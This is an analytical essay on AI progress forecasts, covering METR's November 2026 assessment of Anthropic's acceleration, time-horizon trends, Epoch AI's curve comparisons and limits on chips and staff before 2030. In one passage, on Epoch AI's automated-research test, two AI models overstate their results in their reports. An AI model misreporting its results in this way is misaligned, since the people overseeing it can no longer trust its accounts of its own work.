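*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates, based on METR's November assessment of Anthropic, that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the forecasters' versions, had given less than a 4% chance of that happening so soon. Every forecaster in the group expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, defined as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

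They got to these dates by several routes, which make different assumptions about growth.

| Method | Growth it assumes | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Continues at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Recent trend continues | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Exponential | Mid-2028 |
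| Research speed-up per ECI point | Each point adds more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | Feedback from AI research | February 2027 |

The extrapolation of research taste matters most for the first premise because it gives a date in 2027 even though it is a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation. Progress has already sped up, and the new rate is fast enough if it continues. In this report's growth equation, a step up is sufficient. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on future superexponential growth, but it would no longer hold if METR had overestimated how much progress has sped up.

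The chance of AI that does all white-collar work before 2028 is more fragile because it most likely depends on progress continuing to accelerate. That deadline leaves at most a year after the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, and probably much less.

The February date deserves the least weight. The forecasters obtained it by keeping only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate, which fell in the least likely 4% of the model's predictions. Those runs may be the right ones, or the model may be wrong in a way that affects them all. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later.

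The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians have moved in both directions since April 2025.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
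| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's dates moved about two years later and then at least five years earlier, even though the last milestone is harder than the previous ones. The shift to later dates came mostly from correcting the model, and the shifts to earlier dates came mostly from new data. Swings this large within 20 months suggest that nobody should treat the latest date as settled.

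### Very capable AI on a steady trend

Kwa's response to the sensitivity of the AI Futures Model was to build a simpler one, with 8 parameters instead of 33 and no superexponential growth in capability. Its main equation resembles the one that Jones used for technological progress:

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of software, L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so their effort becomes more concentrated as f rises. At 50% automation each remaining task gets twice as much human effort as before, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as much. Kwa assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and rises along an S-shaped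 curve that never quite reaches 100%.

On these assumptions, AI automates 99% of AI research in late 2032 in the median simulation. By 2035, research output has grown 300-fold to 3,000-fold. Growth in the model can't be superexponential unless labour or computing power grows superexponentially, and Kwa assumes that growth in both slows after 2029. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on superexponential growth. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless AI progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

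With α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output only about 2.5-fold, so most of the growth in the model has to come from computing power, which Kwa assumes will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. The model also assumes that AI keeps taking over a constant share of the remaining work. If AI got stuck at 90% of tasks, it could multiply the effect of labour at most tenfold. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and describes its inputs as educated guesses. The model is better evidence that a steady trend could be enough than for the specific date of 2032.

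Extrapolating revenue is simpler still. The leading AI companies' combined revenue was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this method some weight, but notes that every fast-growing technology industry so far has levelled off.

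Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly argues that if the exponential growth in capability continues, AI will be better than people at nearly everything within a few years. This argument doesn't rely on superexponential growth, so it would still hold if progress were only exponential. But the date depends on what level of capability counts as high enough, so people who agree about the trend can still disagree about the date by years. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts that this prediction will be clearly wrong by the middle of that year, even though it also forecasts that AI will make research engineering at the leading companies perhaps twice as fast by then.

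### Paul Christiano's two forecasts

Paul Christiano helped to invent the training method behind modern chatbots, runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces three public lectures he gave in November 2026. He said there was a high risk that AI would take over from human governments within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months. He also said that these estimates were not based on a quantitative model.

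Christiano's lectures contain one forecast based on a steady trend and another based on acceleration. The first extends the progress made between 2018 and 2026 for four more years. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks this could produce billions of AI systems that are better than the best people at everything and think much faster. He accepts that progress must slow eventually but sees no evidence that it will in those four years. This forecast does not require superexponential growth, so the absence of such growth would threaten it much less than a slowdown in chips or spending around 2030.

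Zvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano also gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. That forecast depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research. Christiano thinks the pace of progress has roughly doubled over the past 6 to 12 months. If it stayed at double, four years of progress at the old rate would take two years. Making that much progress in one year would require an average of four times the old rate, and the ten years of progress in one that Christiano considers possible would require ten times.

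Without any further acceleration, the one-year forecast would therefore fail, or at least slip to around the end of 2028. But a rise to four or ten times the old pace that then levelled off would be enough, and it would be over before anyone could tell whether it had been superexponential. Christiano expects something like this mainly because of mathematics, where, by his account, AI made more progress in October 2026 than in the previous decade. He thinks machine learning is similar enough to follow, though he grants that it is messier and needs more computing power for experiments.

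### A survey that expected slower progress

AI academics have given much later dates. The AI Futures Project describes a 2023 survey in which the academics' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation.

The academics' dates differ from the AI Futures Project's partly because the academics were asked about milestones that cover every kind of work, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be good at AI research. The academics also answered before METR introduced the time horizon, so their dates are a poor guide to what they would expect now.

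Survey respondents' answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap between their forecasts for tasks and for occupations is hard to explain except by the wording. Their answers also differed greatly depending on whether they gave the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability.

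A survey's median isn't calculated from a growth equation, so it has no superexponential term to remove. Dates of 2047 and later don't require superexponential growth. If progress were still exponential in 2030, anyone who held such dates would have no reason to make them later, but clear acceleration would be a strong reason to make them earlier.

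## Whether AI progress has already turned superexponential

The latest forecasts point to 2027 because AI progress seems to have sped up. Public test scores and one company's internal data show faster growth than before, but it is much harder to tell whether growth is still speeding up.

### Shrinking doubling times

In January 2026, METR re-estimated its time horizons with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time depends on how far back the calculation goes.

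| Models included | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (METR rounds this to seven months) |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days |

Superexponential growth would produce shrinking numbers like these, but so would a single change from slow growth to fast. All three rows include the newest models, and each later starting date leaves out more of the slow early years.

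The scores of individual models look more like a single speed-up than continuing acceleration. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o had one of 5 or 6 minutes in May 2024, so the horizon did not double in those 14 months. It then doubled more than five times in 15 months, or once every 12 weeks, to reach 214 minutes with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, came out between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The slow growth before GPT-4o may be partly noise, because the confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes.

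The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On METR's old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new tasks, it was a fifth shorter, even though METR tested mostly the same models.

*METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It suggests the faster pace may be temporary, for instance because companies have been letting models use more computing power on each answer.

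### The end of METR's scale

The trend is least certain for the newest models.

| Model | METR's measurement first published | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Over 16 hours | Too uncertain to be useful |

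The first two rows use METR's January estimates, from before it corrected an error that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to about 20%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it uses. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. It relied on estimates for the rest, and a METR analysis from March 2026 found that only about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

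Errors of this size can bend the curve upwards. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately those with overestimated lengths, so completing them inflates a model's measured horizon. Correcting for this might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any figure from 0% to 60%.

Near the end of the scale, better scores can also lower a model's estimated horizon. If Opus 4.6 had completed every task shorter than 15 minutes, instead of failing a few, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. The curve fitted with METR's formula would have been steeper and so crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

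The estimates also depend heavily on a few tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose by more than one doubling on all the tasks, but by about half a doubling on the private ones alone. Nobody could detect a gradual fall in the doubling time from data this sensitive to the choice of tasks.

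In November 2026, METR extended its scale by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage of them. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

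### Eight curves compared

Time horizon is only one measure, and a curve that fits the past well may predict badly. In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to address both problems by comparing eight curves on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test.

The curves correspond closely to the kinds of growth defined earlier. For time horizon, they mean the following.

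| Curve fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Exponential |
| One line for reasoning models and another for the rest | Step up |
| A line that may change slope once | Exponential or a single change of rate |
| Four curves that keep getting steeper (log-augmented, quadratic, power-law and exponential) | Superexponential, not singular |
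| Hyperbola | Singular |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the early models and used it to predict the later ones. It then added the next model to the early group and repeated the process. The main score was the average error on models released within six months of the last one used in the fit. This is a fair way to score curves with many parameters, because fitting noise in the old data doesn't improve their scores.

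Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. The pair of lines gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started higher than the others and improved two to three times as fast. These conclusions held when Epoch AI selected and spaced the models differently.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the work companies have been training reasoning models to do. It also has only about a year of results from before those models, so a change of pace would be hard to see. The three measures that did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so companies can train models by trial and error.

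The two-line result fits a step up in the growth rate, because the second line is steeper but still straight. Epoch AI's comparison doesn't rule out superexponential growth, since several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures. The comparison is good evidence against a single steady exponential since 2023, but much weaker evidence about what replaced it. The scores are also noisy. For example, Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ECI of 134.3, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7.

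A growth rate that rises for several years may not be a sign of superexponential growth. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate moved towards tenfold as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. When two steady exponentials with different growth rates are added together, the growth rate of the sum rises towards the faster rate but never exceeds it.

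### The S-curve that later models outgrew

The same time-horizon data can also support the opposite conclusion. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and δ₁ and δ₂ set its steepness and timing. An S-curve speeds up until its inflection point and slows down after it. In the best fit, that point falls on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

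The S-curve had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes against the measured horizons, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. This comparison heavily favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential to logarithms. Squared errors in minutes depend mostly on the newest models, whose horizons are longest. A 20% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 173 minutes, counts about 40 times as much as a twofold error on the original GPT-4.

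Later models provide a better test. An S-curve has reached half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the ceiling would be around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same set of tasks, though the low end of its confidence interval was 110. Opus 4.6 reached about 720 minutes on the newer tasks, and Mythos Preview passed 960. Even if METR's estimate for Mythos Preview were twice the true value, the model would be far above the ceiling, so the simple S-curve was wrong.

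Ge and colleagues offered it mainly to show how fragile extrapolation is, and said that continued exponential growth was also plausible. In their second model, capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, with the first inflection in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. Growth shows no sign of slowing after the second date either, since METR reported in its November update that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

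Their general argument still holds. They prove that if capability is the product of several S-curves, it grows exponentially at first, and the growth rate then drops each time a component technology matures. Only new technologies can keep the growth rate up. A run of well-timed breakthroughs would look like a steady exponential, and an unusually good run would look like a step up in the growth rate. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting S-curves. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

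### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Scores on public tests can't show why progress sped up. The best evidence on the cause comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. AI companies do, however, give it access to their models.

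METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the evidence, which includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic refused a small number of requests. It could also redact anything that wasn't public, and it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the report, which was about 100 pages long.

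The main published finding is that AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace. METR also considered the redacted evidence, and its overall judgement is that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

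An earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards was 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October 2026. As Zvi points out, someone who looked only at the public models could reasonably have seen one big jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

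METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's speedup. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. With Anthropic now improving its models at 1.9 times the old pace, AI would contribute about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

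AI probably didn't start the acceleration by itself. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research (quoted in Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*). The researchers responsible told Anthropic in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them much. So human discoveries may have raised the pace first, with AI then doing more and more to sustain it. In that case, the feedback loop could be getting stronger even if the overall pace stayed the same.

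### How much AI is helping researchers

Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect than METR did. In informal polls in October, users of the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

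The two figures may be more compatible than they seem. In Thomas Kwa's simple model, with α at 0.2 as before, a twelvefold increase in labour raises research output only 1.6-fold, close to METR's estimate of what AI contributed. A very large gain in productivity could therefore produce a modest gain in progress, though that doesn't mean the polls were accurate.

Kwa (2026) also estimates the gain from coding agents using the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. AI-written code may well be longer than a person's code for the same job, which would make the estimate too high.

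An experiment avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a poll, but it was a pilot with a single task whose result was easy to measure. Because it compares two AI models, it also doesn't show how much faster either group worked than people without AI.

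METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted the details, so outsiders can't check whether METR considered a shortage of chips for experiments, which could stop a software explosion.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help other companies go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that the claim about what caused the speed-up rests mainly on METR's judgement. The claim about pace is easier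 to check. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on it, but was convinced after testing it with public data.

### A jump, a step or a continuing rise

METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over a year, and different paths can produce the same average. Anthropic's pace might have risen to 1.9 times the old one in October 2025 and stayed there, which would be a one-time increase. Or it might have climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old pace over the year, which also averages 1.9 and is how superexponential growth might begin.

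They are hard to tell apart, as a rough calculation shows. We can estimate the old pace from a line that Anthropic fitted to its models up to Opus 4.6, which rises by about 13.6 AECI points a year.

| Path since October 2025 | Points above the old trend after 6 months | After 12 months | Final pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step up | 6.1 | 12.2 | 1.9 times |
| Steady climb | 3.1 | 12.2 | 2.8 times |

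The paths differ by only three points halfway through the year and agree again at the end. Mythos Preview, which came out in the spring, was 5.8 points above Anthropic's line. That looks like a step, but it was also larger than its predecessors, and larger models often bring a one-off gain. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only one point above the line.

Toby Ord therefore suggests a third reading, that the bigger training run behind Mythos gave a single jump in ability. As Rodriguez describes it, the remaining scores would then show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. A single jump raises the curve without changing its growth rate. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.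 Ord and Shlegeris could both be right, in which case the public evidence supports a smaller acceleration than METR believes in.

Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, also notes that METR's estimate varies more widely than the confidence interval when the method changes, although Rodriguez says that almost every version came out at around two. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own past ones. METR suggests that Anthropic was catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. Ramez Naam had made the catching-up argument about Mythos Preview in the spring, when Claude went from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead. Catching up can make one company's curve steeper for a while without the best available AI improving any faster, and this effect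 ends when the company takes the lead.

AECI may also understate the acceleration, since its mathematics scores have hardly sped up even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems in mathematics. METR couldn't rule out that the acceleration is itself increasing. If that continued, growth would be superexponential.

### Less progress on real work

The strongest evidence against a general acceleration comes from records of how OpenAI and Google use their own models, which Naam draws on in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. The 80% horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, even after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the tools. Estimates based on ECI and METR's benchmark are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times higher) and six hours for Google (41 times higher).

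A gap of that size is, by itself, weak evidence about whether growth is exponential or superexponential. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, which take 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. METR had also expected some gap, because the people it times are new to each problem, and someone who knows the project can be up to ten times faster.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. About five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If roughly the same holds for AECI points, Anthropic's old pace implies a doubling every four and a half months and its new pace implies one every two and a half months, but no similar growth is visible at OpenAI.

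This is good evidence that gains on tidy tasks don't carry over fully to messy ones. It has two weaknesses as a test of the growth rate. Four months is only about one doubling time on METR's trend, so the comparison covers very little growth. Researchers also choose which tasks to give to AI. If they hand over vaguer and harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate on tasks of a given length could stay flat even if the models got much better.

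Naam's evidence is also about what AI can do without human help, whereas METR says that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mostly by assisting people. A researcher whose AI agents fail at one task in five can still work much faster by running ten of them and keeping the results that prove correct. A short autonomous horizon is therefore compatible with research going twice as fast, but it is harder to reconcile with a research loop that is about to run without people.

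*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, suggests the same conclusion. In its test, AI models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but still didn't match the human method, even though they already knew of it.

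For the feedback loop to run without people, AI would have to invent better training methods. The test set a high bar, though, because researchers try many ideas and Epoch AI chose one that had worked, so a typical human researcher might also have failed to match it. The result shows that the loop still depended on people, but a test at one point in time can't show how fast that dependence is shrinking.

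Naam also questions the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR has ruled out only one of those inputs, training compute, as the cause. If the cause is mostly higher spending, the pace should fall back when spending slows. But some of that spending pays for running AI systems that do research, and Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

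### Which kind of growth each result fits

| Result | Best fit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon since 2019 | Step up around 2024 | A gradual bend, hidden by noise at long horizons |
| Epoch AI's three accelerating measures | Step up with reasoning models | Several superexponential curves |
| WeirdML V2 | Steady growth | A step that the short record can't show |
| Ge and colleagues' simple S-curve | None of the three, since it predicted a plateau that later models broke through | A slowdown if breakthroughs stop |
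| AECI at Anthropic | Step up in October 2025 | A one-off jump, or a pace that is still rising |
| Real work at OpenAI | Steady or slow growth | Faster growth hidden by harder tasks |

Epoch AI's failed attempts at automated research aren't in the table, because they measure ability at one moment rather than its growth.

The two accelerations together are a reason to take superexponential growth seriously, although it isn't the best explanation of any single result. ECI began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. METR's baseline for Anthropic starts the month before, so the doubling of the pace in October 2025 is relative to a period when the leading models were already improving faster. If both changes are real and apply to the same models, the pace nearly quadrupled in two steps 18 months apart. Growth whose pace keeps stepping up without limit is superexponential, even if the pace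 is constant between steps. At the same interval, the next doubling of the pace would come around April 2027. But that interval comes from only two breaks, one in the best models from any company and the other in a single company's models, and Anthropic may partly have been catching up.

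## What would have to be observed by 2030

If the pace of AI progress doubled again around April 2027, that would be its third increase in three years, which would suggest a pattern but not establish one. Forecasters usually look to about 2030 for an answer, because by then AI companies may be unable to keep progress going just by adding chips and people.

### Why 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates the growth of the main inputs to AI through 2030.

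| Input | Recent growth per year | Level in 2030 if growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train the largest model | 4 to 5 times | 1,000 times the largest of 2025 |
| Cost of training a leading model | 2 to 3 times | Billions of dollars, on hardware worth about $200 billion |
| Training data for language models | 2.7 times | More than all public text written by people |
| Power for the largest training run | 2.1 times | About 10 gigawatts |
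| Total capacity of the world's leading AI chips | 2.3 times | About 60 times that of 2025 |

Epoch AI expects all of this growth to continue until 2030. It is most confident up to 2028, because spending plans already cover the clusters companies would need until then. Public human-written text may run out, but companies can also train on images, video, and problems that AI systems generate and solve themselves. Ten gigawatts is more than almost any power plant produces, so a company might have to spread one training run over several sites.

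Training runs and the chip supply can't both keep growing at their current rates much longer. In 2025, one of the largest training runs used about 2.5% of the world's leading AI chips. If training runs keep growing 4 to 5 times a year and don't last longer, a single run would need 40% to 120% of the world's leading AI chips in 2030. Several companies train models of this size at once, so by about 2030 training runs could grow no faster than the chip supply.

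80,000 Hours argues that growth in the chip supply will slow too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, already devotes about half of its most advanced capacity to AI, so that share can double only once more. After that, supply depends on how fast TSMC can build factories and how fast ASML can make the machines that print the circuits. Even if ASML makes as many machines as it can, chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power for AI would grow about 50% a year instead of three- to fivefold, and two years' worth of progress would take three to five years.

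Research staff are the other limit. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the industry can't keep hiring at that rate without running out of talented people. 80,000 Hours expects hiring to slow in the early 2030s. If chips and hiring both slowed dramatically, progress that now takes two years might take five to seven.

These limits may arrive later than 2030. Epoch AI found no input that would clearly stop the trend before then, and 80,000 Hours accepts that more spending could delay some of them. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the last five years, little compared with the trillions AI might earn.

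The limits may also matter less than they seem. Epoch AI thought AI might solve FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as early as 2027 if trends continued. GPT-6 Astra saturated an even harder tier of the benchmark in September 2026. This is one test in a field where AI improves unusually fast, but it shows that capability can improve faster than a forecast based on inputs would predict.

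Slower growth in inputs would make a feedback loop easier to detect. Suppose capability depended only on computing power, and the growth of computing power fell from 3 times a year to 1.5 times. A time horizon that had been doubling every four months would then double about every eleven. If it kept doubling every four, something else would be making up for the slower growth in computing power, most likely AI's own contribution to research. After 2029, even a constant doubling time could therefore be evidence of a strong feedback loop, but people would miss it if they didn't check the inputs.

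### Five paths from one starting point

Suppose the best AI system in March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and the horizon was doubling every four months. This table shows how the horizon could grow from there, counting 2,000 hours as a year of work. The first row uses the slower doubling time from before 2024, and the D/s formula gives the dates in the last column.

| Path | Horizon in December 2028 | Horizon in December 2030 | Doubling time has halved by | Horizon becomes infinite |
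|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 10 weeks | 2.3 years | Never | Never |
| Doubles every 4 months | 2.4 years | About 150 years | Never | Never |
| Each doubling takes 2% less time | 3.9 years | About 800 years | July 2034 | November 2042 |
| Each doubling takes 5% less time | 11 years | About 165,000 years | July 2029 | November 2032 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 760 years | Infinite | November 2027 | July 2029 |

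The paths differ enormously by 2030 but only slightly at first. In December 2026, nine months after the start, the steady four-month path gives a horizon of 76 hours and the 10% path gives 86. No measurement so far has been precise enough to distinguish them. Even in November 2027, when the doubling time on the 10% path has halved, its horizon is only three times as long as that of the steady path. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned much more than a factor of three.

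If the horizon is still doubling every four months at the end of 2030, the 10% and 5% versions are wrong. Under the 10% version, the horizon would have reached infinity more than a year earlier, and under the 5% version, its doubling time would have fallen to little more than a month.

A straight line until 2030 would not rule out the 2% version. Its doubling time would have fallen only from 4 months to 2.9, and a constant doubling time of 3.4 months would lead to the same horizon in December 2030. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 changed by a fifth when METR revised its set of tasks, so such a slow fall could easily go undetected. A straight line also can't rule out a bend that starts later, for example if AI takes over most of the research only in 2031.

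The starting point is uncertain too. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of more than 16 hours. Todd guessed about 40 hours from the model's score on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. The same method suggested about 6 hours at an 80% success rate, but METR later measured about 3. If the steady path starts within the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 (5 to 66 hours), it reaches about 50 to 640 years of work in December 2030.

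The date at which a curve reaches infinity depends heavily on the first doubling time but not on the starting horizon. If the first doubling took three months, the 10% path would reach infinity in September 2028. If it took seven, the path would not reach infinity until January 2032, so the horizon would still be finite at the end of 2030, but the doubling time would have halved by February 2029. Shrinking doubling times are therefore a safer sign to look for than an infinite horizon.

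Nobody will be able to measure most of these horizons directly. On the steady four-month path, the horizon passes a month of work in spring 2027 and a year in July 2028. To find out how hard such tasks are, METR would need people to spend that long on each one. The time horizon will probably stop being useful before the 5% version's date in July 2029, so a test by 2030 also has to draw on other evidence.

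### Observations that would count

The thresholds in this table are judgements. Each requires the measure to keep rising, because a single jump could take it past any fixed level.

| Observation | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Shrinking doubling times | From four months to two or less by mid-2029, with at least three model generations in a row improving faster than the last |
| Progress that inputs don't explain | The computing power needed for a given score falls tenfold a year for two years, compared with tenfold every two years now |
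| AI-attributed acceleration | Above 3 by the end of 2028, and higher at each later assessment |
| Shorter generation times | Half their 2026 length by 2029, and still falling |
| The same pattern outside code and mathematics | Doubling times on office work and other sciences also halve by 2029 |
| Economic acceleration | Growth in output and in productivity both well outside their historical range for two years, and still rising |

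An unusually large training run could make doubling times seem to shrink. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. A company can't repeat a jump like that every few months, so the threshold requires doubling times to shrink over several generations of models.

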